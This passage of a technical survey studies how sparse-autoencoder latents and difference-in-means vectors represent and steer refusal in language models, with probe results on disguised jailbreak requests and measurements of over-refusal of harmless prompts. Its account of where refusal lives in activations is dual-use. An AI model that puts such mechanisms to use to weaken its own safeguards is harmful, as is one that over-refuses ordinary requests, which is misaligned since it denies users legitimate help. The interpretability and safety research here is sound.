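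These groupings could still arise if the model misjudged some prompts as it read the formatting tokens. To test this, the study followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions represented harm, both should have produced "Certainly". The harmfulness directions also varied more between categories than the refusal directions did, which fits Yeo and colleagues' division into category-specific and shared latents.

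Harm may not be the only input to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of OLMo-3 7B's activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Swapping the component along a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping the components along a broader set of moral directions. But about three-quarters of the input to refusal lay outside those moral directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal appeared to depend on broader moral content.

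### Tracing refusal back to earlier layers

Yeo and colleagues built on work by Lee and colleagues (2025), who searched for latents causally upstream of the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Their method also uses gradients, but its target is the refusal direction instead of the first word of the reply. Let R be the component of the layer 15 activation along the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. The score of a latent in layer 5 is

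score = dᵢ · ∇R

where ∇R is the gradient of R with respect to the layer 5 activation. Increasing a latent by one unit adds dᵢ to the activation, so the score estimates how much R would change. Lee and colleagues summed it over all the tokens in the prompt.

The researchers used three harmless requests that the model answered but came close to refusing. For a request about hugging someone, the top latents included sexual content, sexual violence and domination. For a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, they included death and infectious disease, and for a request about getting a client to pay, they included scams and fakes. Adding these latents to the activations made the model refuse and give a matching reason. With the infectious disease latent, for example, the refusal cited the risk of creating a dangerous pathogen. The latents with the most negative scores for the hugging request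 concerned greetings and friendly gestures.

This makes the method promising for studying over-refusal, because it can suggest what the model mistook a harmless request for. But Lee and colleagues wrote the three prompts by hand to be borderline, and they do not expect the top latents to be as interpretable for requests far from the border. If the refusal direction also encodes harmfulness, so does the target R, and a latent could then raise the score by making the request look more harmful without making a refusal more likely.

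### Predicting refusal on unfamiliar prompts

If the selected latents track refusal, a classifier that uses only those latents should predict whether the model refuses, even when that doesn't match whether the request is harmful. Yeo and colleagues tested this with WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset that includes plain harmful requests and harmful requests rewritten to look innocent. They trained a raw probe and a probe on the refusal latents to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested both probes on new plain harmful requests and on disguised ones that the model had answered.

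In this test, the correct label for a disguised request was "harmless" because the model had not refused it. The test therefore measured how well the probes predicted the model's behaviour, not how well they detected harm.

| Model | Probe | Accuracy on plain requests | Accuracy on disguised requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Raw activations | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal latents | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
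| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw activations | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal latents | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The raw probe on Llama labelled almost every disguised request harmful. These labels are wrong as predictions of refusal but correct for a monitor meant to detect harmful requests. The refusal latents would miss most of these requests for the same reason that the model answered them. Someone monitoring a deployed model might want both probes, since the model may be about to mistakenly answer a request that only the raw probe flags.

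The result seems to contradict the studies in which raw probes did at least as well as SAE probes. One difference is that Yeo and colleagues selected latents for their effect on refusal, while the other studies usually selected them for how well they separated the labels. The raw probe was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on labels for harm rather than for what the model did.

### Latents that detect and latents that act

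Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure separately how well a latent detects a concept and how well it produces one. Both measures use the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, the team boosts the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's predictions and calculate

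output score = change in (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

In Gemma 2 2B, a latent in layer 8 that fired on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

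Few of the latents sampled from Gemma 2 2B and 9B scored high on both measures. High input scores typically appeared in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. This may be why latents chosen by their labels often steer poorly.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. This filter raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The filtered score at layer 20 is almost three times the 0.191 that AxBench had reported for SAEs, but part of that difference was present without the filter. Each latent in the test belongs to one concept, so filtering out latents also removes concepts, and the remaining concepts may be easier to steer toward.

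Latents usually score low on both measures in the middle layers, where refusal directions tend to work best, so filtering by output score could discard a latent that causes refusal by activating other latents in later layers.

### Following a latent's connections

A latent that has its effect through later layers should be easier to understand from the latents it affects. Anthropic tested this in May 2026 with latents from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE and models how a network's layers transform activations. The team estimated each latent's strongest downstream connections from the model's weights and from how often pairs of latents are active together.

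In one example, two latents fired on "green" and promoted words for green. When the team asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second connected mainly to latents for the numerical colour codes used in web design, and suppressing it changed the model's answer when the team asked about the code for green.

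The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group from most to least likely to be that one, and scored the position of the correct latent:

normalized rank = (position − 1) / (number of latents − 1)

A score of 0 means that the model always put the correct latent first, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

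| Information about each latent | Normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Example passages | 0.457 |
| Example passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Example passages and downstream latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Example passages alone were barely better than guessing, and adding the promoted tokens hardly helped. Downstream latents helped more, although even the best score was far from 0. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and with only ten groups, the differences between the scores are uncertain. None of the groups was specifically about refusal, but a search for refusal latents can easily produce similar lookalikes. Their downstream connections could help researchers decide which to test first.

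## Turning selected latents into a direction

Researchers have to combine the selected latents into one vector before they can steer a model with them or compare them with the difference-in-means vector. Combining them carelessly can bring back the harm and topic features that researchers had left out.

### Three ways to combine latents

The simplest direction is the decoder direction of a single latent:

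v = dᵢ

Steering adds a multiple of v to the activations. Basing v on one latent avoids mixing latents, but if the SAE has split refusal by topic, that latent will represent only part of it.

Jørgensen and Hansen steer by fixing the latent's value instead. If the latent has the value zᵢ at some token and the target is α, the new activation is

x′ = x + (α − zᵢ) dᵢ

so tokens where the latent is already strong get a smaller push. They also tuned α separately for each latent, whereas AxBench used one strength for all of them. This may account for some of the improvement they reported.

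A second option is to average K decoder directions:

v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K

The average covers more of a split feature, but its length depends on how much the directions overlap. Ten directions of length 1 have an average of length 1 if they are identical, but only 0.32 if they are all at right angles to each other. The same steering strength can therefore change the activations by very different amounts. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) corrects for this when it adds directions together. Its Gemma directions are almost exactly at right angles and their sum has length 1.72, while the sum of its Qwen directions has length 1.91. Rescaling every combined vector to length 1 before comparison avoids the problem.

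The third option weights each latent by how much its average value differs between the two sets of prompts. We encode every activation, set all latents outside the selected set S to zero, decode, and take the difference in means. The decoder's constant cancels, which leaves

v = Σ (mean zᵢ on refused prompts − mean zᵢ on answered prompts) dᵢ, summed over the latents in S

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) also takes the difference in means of latent values instead of raw activations, to steer a model towards a particular language. Encoding activations as latents does not by itself remove unwanted features. In the earlier two-dimensional example, keeping both latents gives the same mixed vector as before, (2.6, 0.8), while keeping only the refusal latent gives the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8).

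Mistakes in selecting latents affect averaging and weighting differently. Three of the invented latents from the previous section have mean differences of 4.5 for declining a request, 1.5 for a request for instructions and 9.0 for violent subject matter. The table shows the cosine similarity between each combined vector and the direction for declining, assuming the three decoder directions are at right angles.

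| Selected latents | Average | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Declining only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Declining and request for instructions | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Declining and violent subject matter | 0.71 | 0.45 |

Weighting limits the effect of a weak irrelevant latent, but a strong one dominates the vector. Harm latents are often strong on harmful prompts, so the latents for the weighted version need to be selected carefully.

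All three vectors are better suited to steering than to detecting refusal, because only the encoder corrects for the overlap between features. A monitor should therefore use the latents' values instead of the combined vector.

### Why the encoder misreads a difference vector

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that feeding a difference-in-means vector r into the encoder gives a misleading picture of which latents it contains. Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They built it from 340 pairs of prompts for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and decomposed it with a Gemma Scope SAE.

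One problem is the vector's length. The encoder computes f(W_enc r + b_enc), and training sets the constants in b_enc to suit real activations, which are much longer than r. With a short vector, W_enc r is small and the constants determine most of the output. A vector of zeros contains no features at all, yet the SAE's output for it was almost the same as for the corrigibility vector. Four latents were in the top five for both:

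| Latent | Value for corrigibility vector | Value for zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Stretching r to the length of a real activation does not help, because the subtraction has also removed something the encoder expects. Activations have default components that are present whatever the prompt. If m is the default part and u the part that depends on the prompt, the encoder computes

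W_enc m + W_enc u + b_enc

before applying f. Training chooses b_enc so that it roughly cancels W_enc m. In a difference vector, m has cancelled already, so for a vector stretched by a factor c the encoder computes

c W_enc (u₁ − u₂) + b_enc

and nothing offsets b_enc. Latent 4888 shows the effect. Ordinary activations are strongly negative along its direction, so its constant is large and positive, and the latent fires on any vector that lacks the default part.

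The encoder also cannot represent the negative amounts of some features in a difference vector, because an SAE's latents never go below zero. Among the latents that fired on either kind of prompt in the corrigibility data, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. The encoder gives these latents a value of zero when applied to r, as if they were absent.

A negative amount of one latent in a vector can make an unrelated latent fire. Latent 14004 was active on the prompts without corrigibility, so the vector contained a negative amount of it. Latent 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine of −0.82, so it fired when the encoder was applied to the vector, although it rarely fired on either kind of prompt. A refusal vector could similarly appear to contain an irrelevant feature because it contains a negative amount of another, such as a friendly tone.

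Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations separately and then subtracting. The encoder then receives only real activations, and the differences between latent values can be negative. The weighted construction and the reconstruction test by Kissane and colleagues both use this method. However, each difference now includes the errors of two reconstructions.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead train a small SAE on differences between activations. They match each token's activation in one set with the most similar activation in the other, then subtract. The SAE has only 16 latents, and its decoder has no constant term. Because the SAE learns from differences, it can give a decrease in a feature its own latent, so it matters less that latents can't be negative.

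They applied this to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using replies labelled severely unsafe or safe in a safety dataset. The resulting "unsafe" vector contained directions representing explosives, hacking and manipulation, but also ones that made the model describe a request as illegal or prohibited. A causal test suggested that these refusal-like parts affect behaviour, mainly in the earlier of the two layers tested. So a vector meant to represent either harm or refusal can contain both.

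To test whether the separated directions were purer, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered a model with each one on 128 ordinary instructions and had a language model name the main concept the steering introduced. In seven of eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, these concepts were on average more alike than those from the full difference-in-means vector. Part of the gain came from filtering out directions without a clear meaning, since the same filter also improved a random sample of difference vectors.

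### Amplifying the selected latents

A less drastic approach keeps the original activation and enlarges only the selected part. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, multiply the selected latents by a factor m, leave the others unchanged, decode, and add the reconstruction error back. The new activation is

x′ = x + (m − 1) Σ zᵢ dᵢ, summed over the selected latents

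Taking the difference in means of these activations gives

v = r + (m − 1) Σ (difference in mean zᵢ) dᵢ

where r is the ordinary difference-in-means vector. When m is large, v approaches the direction of the weighted construction. When m is small, it keeps more of what the SAE failed to capture, along with more of the unwanted features. In the two-dimensional example, amplifying the refusal latent tenfold turns (2.6, 0.8) into (8, 8) and raises the cosine with refusal from 0.81 to 0.99.

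That result assumes perfect selection. Zhao and colleagues rank each latent by the absolute difference between its means in the two sets, divided by the sum of its variances. Like the other difference-based rules, this rule can select harm latents.

They tested six concepts, none of them refusal, and measured how much steering changed the share of replies showing the desired property. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

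| Concept | Difference-in-means | With amplified latents | Raw probe | With amplified latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% | 10% | 22% |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Short-term reward | 12% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% | 18% | 22% |
| Political speech | 20% | 36% | 12% | 22% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% | −2% | 8% |

The gains range from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the replies stayed about as relevant to the topic. But each concept had only 50 test prompts, so the gain for corrigibility with difference-in-means amounts to one reply. The method also has two extra settings, the number of latents and the factor m. The search tried 35 combinations for Llama, which gave the method more chances to do well by luck.

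A control experiment gives better evidence that the selection matters. When the team amplified latents outside the selected set, success generally fell, though in some cases it hardly changed. They suggest that some excluded latents also carry parts of the concept.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) reimplemented this method as a baseline. The task was to make a model ask one of seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives, without naming the kind in the prompt. Morise's own method chooses weights that should bring the latents' firing rates close to those in example questions, and excludes latents that would move the model too far from a reference set of text. It beat the baseline on six of the seven kinds in Llama 3.1 8B and on most in Gemma 2 9B. Weighting latents by a large difference between two sets of prompts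 is therefore reasonable, but probably not the best choice.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Each of these constructions produces one vector, which may not be enough if a model refuses in several ways. Joad and colleagues computed separate difference-in-means vectors for eleven categories in the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some categories covered harmful requests, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They computed each vector from at least 32 prompts that called for some form of refusal and an equal number of harmless ones.

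The cosines between these vectors in Gemma ranged from −0.06 (over-refusal and incomplete requests) to 0.92 (hate speech and crime). Sampling noise cannot explain the low values, because vectors from repeated samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

Some of the similarity may arise because ten of the eleven categories took their harmless prompts from the same pool, so their vectors all subtract nearly the same average. If the averages for two categories and the harmless pool were all at right angles to each other and equally long, the two difference vectors would have a cosine of 0.5 without sharing any refusal feature. The effect evidently varies, since the general safety vector also uses this pool but has cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the vectors for the four categories unrelated to safety.

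The vectors pointed in different directions but had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to activations. At the highest strength, all eleven made Gemma refuse at least 98% of harmful prompts and 88% of harmless ones. This similarity is weak evidence by itself, because any vectors that make a model refuse nearly everything will have similar refusal rates.

The results at lower strengths are more informative. At strength 60, Gemma refused 47% of harmless prompts with the vector for incomplete requests and all of them with the vector for crime. But the crime vector at strength 30 gave almost the same result as the vector for questions that treat the model as a person did at strength 60, with Gemma refusing 66% of harmless prompts and nearly all harmful ones in both cases. The vectors seem to differ mainly in how strongly they act, and strengthening any of them increases refusals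 of both harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way.

The baseline refusal rates for these comparisons are unclear. The test set was supposed to contain equal numbers of prompts that the unsteered model refused and answered, so the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts should both start at 50%. But in the detailed results for Llama, they start at 44% and 26%, respectively. Comparing the vectors with one another is therefore safer than relying on the absolute rates.

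The style of refusal did change with the vector, which a count of refusals does not show. Steering with the vector for incomplete requests made the model say that it did not understand, while steering with the vector for unqualified advice made it add professional disclaimers.

Joad and colleagues also built SAE directions by averaging the decoder directions of the latents with the largest firing-rate differences. In Gemma these mostly behaved like the original vectors, and random sets of latents had much weaker effects. In Llama, the SAE direction for crime at the highest strength raised refusal overall, but the model refused 98% of harmless prompts and only 59% of harmful ones, the opposite of the intended pattern.

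Another of their comparisons tests the idea of a single refusal feature more directly. It takes the difference in average activations between refused and answered prompts, once for harmful prompts and once for harmless ones. Each difference should isolate refusal. If both kinds of refusal used one feature and nothing else differed, the two vectors would have a cosine of 1. In Gemma it was about 0.28. Refused prompts also differ from answered ones in severity and wording, so this does not prove that there are two refusal features, but it is far from what we would expect from a single shared feature.

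*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It counts the principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) needed to capture 80% of the variance. Over-refusals needed substantially more components than refusals of harmful requests, though this could partly reflect a wider range of topics among the over-refused prompts. The average direction for over-refusals was also less aligned with the general refusal direction than the direction for harmful requests was.

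### Is there a shared core of latents?

To explain why different vectors have similar effects, Joad and colleagues propose that refusal uses a core of shared latents plus a tail of specialised ones, such as latents for audio transcription or help with crime. For each category, they listed the 1,000 latents with the largest firing-rate differences out of 16,384. If each list were an independent draw from the N latents that appear in at least one list, the expected number in all eleven would be

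N × (1,000 / N)¹¹

The table compares this with the actual overlap at three layers of Gemma.

| Layer | Latents in at least one list | Latents in all eleven lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | about 1,400 | 591 | 34 |
| 20 | about 1,435 | 517 | 27 |
| 31 | about 1,580 | 421 | 10 |

The overlap is far greater than chance, but the shared latents are not necessarily refusal latents. At layer 20, the lists for over-refusal and incomplete requests share 849 latents, although their vectors are almost at right angles. The lists for crime and for a second set of harmful requests share only 789, even though their vectors have a cosine of 0.89. If the overlap measured shared refusal features, we would expect the second pair to share more.

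Latents that fire on most prompts could explain part of it. A latent that fires on all 32 refused prompts and 30 of the 32 harmless ones has firing rates that differ by only 0.06, but that may be enough to put it in a list of 1,000. Reusing the same harmless prompts makes such latents likely to recur.

The lists may also be too long for the data. If about 100 latents are active on each prompt, 32 refused prompts produce at most 3,200 active values, many of them from the same latents. If fewer than 1,000 latents have a positive difference, the rest of the list must be latents that score zero or less, including some that never fire. A ranking that breaks ties by latent number would then put many of the same inactive latents in every list.

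The test would be more convincing if it selected latents by a minimum difference, such as 0.3, instead of taking a fixed number. It would also be more convincing if it built control lists from contrasts unrelated to refusal, such as recipes against the same harmless prompts, and excluded from the refusal core any latents that also appear in them.

A smaller shared core remains plausible because some of the highest-ranked latents recurred across very different categories. Latent 7137, for example, got a label about malware on crime prompts and one about translating attached media on prompts beyond the model's abilities. This could be a general refusal latent whose automated labels reflect the prompts used to generate them.

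Two vectors could also combine the same harm, refusal and apology latents in different proportions and so point in quite different directions. The lists would not show this difference, because they include only which latents distinguish the prompts, not their weights.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for several refusal directions without an SAE. They used gradient descent to find vectors that influence refusal while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. Adding such a vector was more effective at making the model refuse harmless instructions than adding the difference-in-means vector.

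They then extended the search from single vectors to whole regions. A concept cone is the set of all vectors

v = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where b₁ to b_N are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Every vector in the cone should affect refusal. The weights cannot be negative because subtracting a refusal vector would work against the others. In two dimensions the cone is a quarter of a plane, and in five it is 1/32 of the space.

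The team found such cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Vectors sampled from the cones worked less reliably as the cones' dimension rose, and reliability fell faster in smaller Qwen2.5 models. One possible reason is that larger models have higher-dimensional activations, with room for more separate directions.

Many effective directions can work through the same mechanism. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the later layers use only the second entry of the activation to determine whether the model refuses. Adding (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.6, 0.8) then has the same effect on refusal, although the two vectors have a cosine of only 0.28. This could also be why the eleven vectors of Joad and colleagues have such similar effects.

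Wollschläger and colleagues therefore asked whether the directions influence each other. Even when two directions are at right angles, the nonlinear operations in a layer can turn a change along one into a change along the other. For a trained refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, they found that intervening on either one changed how strongly later layers represented the other. They call two directions representationally independent if intervening on either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer.

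Even under this stricter condition, several directions affected refusal more than random vectors did, though each new one tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, combining them had a larger effect than using one, which suggests that they do not all act through the same mechanism. Changes to the prompt text alone could also alter how strongly the model represented one of these directions.

The team trained all the directions towards the same example replies, which may have kept the team from finding more distinct mechanisms. The directions are also unlabelled, so one might represent harm, another caution and another the wording of an apology.

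An SAE could help here because its latents also cannot be negative, so the weighted sums of its decoder directions form a cone too. Encoding real prompts and checking which latents vary with each trained direction would show whether the trained directions correspond to recognisable features. If they do, the cone and the shared core may describe the same structure.

### How many directions are enough?

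Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measure how many directions it takes to control refusal. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the number of directions beyond which adding more improves control only a little. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, counting a steered reply as a success only if it was also coherent.

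One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and several different directions worked about equally well. This fits both the original single-direction result and the cones.

When models were instructed to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably control their refusals of harmless requests, and the directions for harmful requests had little effect on these refusals. In Qwen, intervening with several directions also made replies incoherent.

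Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry, but the way they found the directions could also explain the result. They compared activations at the end of the prompt for harmful requests, but at the end of the complete reply for general refusal, after the model had already refused or answered. The five directions found there may represent how a reply ends rather than the decision to refuse. Repeating the experiment with activations from just before the reply, with and without the instruction to refuse, would help distinguish these explanations.

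## Testing whether the direction controls refusal

A direction built from well-chosen latents may still have little influence on what the model does. To test this, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether the model refuses more often. The experiment is easy to run, but its results are easy to misread because almost any large disturbance to the activations changes how often a model refuses, and a reply that opens like a refusal can go on to answer the question.

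### The test and its controls

Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1. Steering replaces an activation x with

x′ = x + αv

where α is the dose. A dose means little until we compare it with the typical length of x, which varies enormously between models. Kazei measured typical lengths of about 1,640 in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, 326 in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and 39 in the last layer of Llama 3.2 3B. A dose of 300 is therefore a modest push for Qwen, about as long as the activation itself for Gemma, and nearly eight times as long for Llama.

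The test requires adding v at several strengths. If v controls refusal, refusals should rise steadily with strength, starting at low strengths where the model otherwise works normally. If refusals appear only at a strength that also ruins the model's arithmetic, adding v may simply have disrupted the model.

At each dose, researchers should measure how often the model refuses harmful prompts, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how well it does on tasks unrelated to refusal. Subtracting the second rate from the first helps, because adding the same vector to every activation pushes the model towards refusing every prompt. If both rates rise equally, the model has become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The difference is only a rough guide, because it has to shrink as refusals of harmful prompts approach 100%.

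These measurements need different prompts from those used to choose the latent, layer and dose, because a search over many combinations can find one that works on the search prompts only by chance.

Detecting refusals by stock phrases, as Arditi and colleagues did, is too crude here, because a reply that starts with "I'm sorry to hear that" and then gives full instructions would count as a refusal. The judge, usually another language model, should read the whole reply and have a category for broken text. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of steering towards refusal, sorts replies into harmful answers, explicit refusals, other safe replies and "collapse", which covers empty, repetitive, contradictory or otherwise unusable text. Without the last category, a broken model can look safe, because gibberish contains no harmful instructions.

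The test also needs controls. Adding random directions of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the change to the activations. The test needs several random directions, since any one may have an unusual effect. The decoder directions of randomly chosen latents, added at the same length, are a stricter control because real activations vary along them and they may disturb the model more than random vectors do.

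Another control is to start the model's reply with a typical refusal opening, without editing the activations. Language models tend to continue a reply the way it began, so a vector that only promotes "I'm sorry" could produce many complete refusals.

### A latent that controls the first word

Kazei ran most of these checks on Qwen3-1.7B. The refusals are about missing knowledge, not harm. The model declines some questions, usually with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and confidently gives wrong answers to others. Kazei tested whether pushing the model along the direction could turn the wrong answers into refusals.

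This test used latent 2191, which, as described earlier, fired on all 147 refusals and on 49% of wrong answers. Kazei selected it before any steering because it was the only latent that ranked in the top eight on three measures of association with refusal. However, the test questions came from the same benchmark as the selection data.

Kazei added the latent's decoder direction once, to the last token of the prompt, at the output of the last layer. The test used 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. At a dose of 200, none of the 30 replies began with a typical refusal word. At 400, 11 did, and at 750, which is 46% of the typical activation length, all 30 did.

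A judge that read these replies in full counted only 30% as refusals at a dose of 750 and 27% at 1,500. In one example from a similar push along a probe direction, the model originally named the wrong director for a film. After the push, it began with "As of 2024" and named a different wrong director.

Forcing the opening word had much the same effect. When Kazei made the model begin with "As" without changing its activations, 37% of the replies ended as refusals. When it began with "No", 27% did.

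This similarity follows from where Kazei applied the push. The output of the last layer at the final prompt token affects only the choice of the next token. Attention inside the layers carries information from the prompt to later tokens, but that information is already fixed before the push. The push could therefore affect the reply only through its first token. Since Kazei always used the model's most likely next token, any vector that produced the same first token would have produced an identical reply. The experiment shows that latent 2191 can control the opening, but it could not have shown control over anything else. A push in a middle layer, or on every token of the reply, could influence later tokens directly, so comparing it with a forced opening would be more informative.

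The opening of a reply does not reliably show whether the model refused. A large push along the probe direction made all 30 replies to questions that the model normally answers correctly open like refusals, but about half still gave the right answer. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the model had probably not been refusing questions it could have answered correctly.

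Kazei also tested three random directions and a probe trained on shuffled labels. At doses of 500 to 1,500, these produced refusal openings for up to 40% of the wrong answers and complete refusals for up to 13%, compared with 10% and 0% without steering. The real directions produced refusal openings for 97% to 100% and complete refusals for 27% to 30%. Direction clearly matters for the opening, but steering equally strongly in an arbitrary direction might account for a good part of the complete refusals. Qwen3-1.7B judged its own replies. A Claude model graded 60 of the steered replies without seeing Qwen's labels and agreed with 85% of them.

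In the same experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, an excessive push of 300 led the judge to count 75% of the 12 wrong answers as refusals in one direction and 83% in the opposite direction. None of these replies used the usual refusal openings. If v and −v both increase refusals, the effect comes from the size of the push, not its direction.

In Gemma 2 2B, steering at about six times the activation length raised complete refusals among wrong answers from 0% to 87%, which at first made the model look much easier to steer. At 0.3 and 0.9 times the activation length, the rates were only 30% and 40%, compared with 3% to 20% for two random directions. The steering was applied in layer 19 of 26, so in this model it could affect more than the first word.

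### Prediction and control are different

Latent 2191's decoder direction is only weakly aligned with the probe's directions. Its cosine similarity is 0.16 with the probe direction trained on the full set of refusals and wrong answers, and 0.25 with the version trained only on questions about recent events, which Kazei used for steering. Both values are well above the 0.02 typical of random directions.

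Both directions can nevertheless make the model open with a refusal. Kazei compared them with a third direction on 201 wrong answers. This third direction came from adjusting a vector until it made refusal openings as likely as possible on a separate set of wrong answers. The table gives the share of replies that opened with a refusal, with doses as a fraction of the typical activation length.

| Direction | Dose 0.12 | Dose 0.30 | Dose 0.46 | Dose 0.91 |
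|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 22% | 35% | 45% | 92% |
| Latent 2191 | 40% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimised for refusal openings | 54% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The probe is the weakest of the three at steering, but it predicts refusal better than the latent does. Its AUC for separating refusals from wrong answers was 0.944, compared with 0.895 for the activation's component along the latent's direction. Kazei also trained a second probe on activations taken just before the model's final rescaling step. It classified the questions almost as accurately as the original (88.9% compared with 89.4%), but at a dose of 0.9 it produced refusal openings in only 41% of cases, compared with 92% for the original.

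The raw probe in AxBench was also better at prediction than at steering, probably because its weights cancel out related features. Here, the model chooses the first word based on how well the final activation aligns with its output vectors for words such as "As". Any vector that contains enough of those output vectors will produce a refusal opening, whatever else it contains.

For example, a dose of 1,500 along the steering probe's direction includes a push of 0.25 × 1,500 = 375 along latent 2191. A push of about that size along the latent alone changed only around a third of the openings in the 30-question test. Kazei points out that the probe direction also promotes other refusal openings, such as "There", which may account for the rest of the probe direction's effect.

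A latent can also predict refusal well but have a different effect from the one its label suggests. Latent 14034 fired on 97% of refusals, and its decoder direction promotes "Sorry" and "Oops". When Kazei added this direction at doses of 750 and 1,500, none of the 60 replies opened with either word. At the higher dose, 13 of 30 replies began with "There" instead.

Even for latent 2191, the effective doses look unnaturally high. The latent averaged 268 on real refusals and 93 on wrong answers. If its decoder direction has length 1, adding 200 would raise its value on a typical wrong answer to about 293, slightly above the level of a real refusal. At that dose, none of the 30 replies in the first test changed, although 40% of those in the larger test began with a refusal opening. This latent is therefore probably not enough to produce most refusal openings at its natural strength, and other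 features must contribute. Che and Li found the same problem with the latent for unrecognised names in Gemma 2 2B. The estimate for Qwen is rough, because the SAE came from the base model and explained only half of the variance in these activations.

### What steering with a refusal latent costs

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear account of the side effects in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They worked with Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, and an SAE on its sixth layer. They collected 52 latents that were active while the model refused one harmful request, then fixed each in turn at a high value. Latent 22373 increased refusals the most.

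The table shows the results on WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes requests disguised as role-play. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Setting | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | Difference | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 52.3 | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 51.4 | 68.0% | 83.5% |
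| Latent 22373 fixed at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 50.0 | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent 22373 fixed at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 27.7 | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Latent 20528 fixed at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 59.6 | 57.5% | 76.9% |

Latent 22373 made the model refuse far more unsafe prompts, but it did not improve the model's ability to distinguish them from safe ones at either value. Joad and colleagues later saw a similar trade-off with their eleven refusal vectors. Latent 20528 separated safe from unsafe prompts better, which suggests that the search should have ranked latents by the difference between the refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts rather than by refusals of unsafe prompts alone. Written instructions had the smallest effect on refusal but left the model's abilities intact. Prompting also outperformed latents for steering in AxBench.

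The lower scores on MMLU and GSM8K are harder to explain, since these questions are harmless. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers, but the model made more mistakes, and on MMLU it chose option C much more often than the other options. The SAE's reconstruction error did not cause the drop, since the model scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K when run on unsteered reconstructions.

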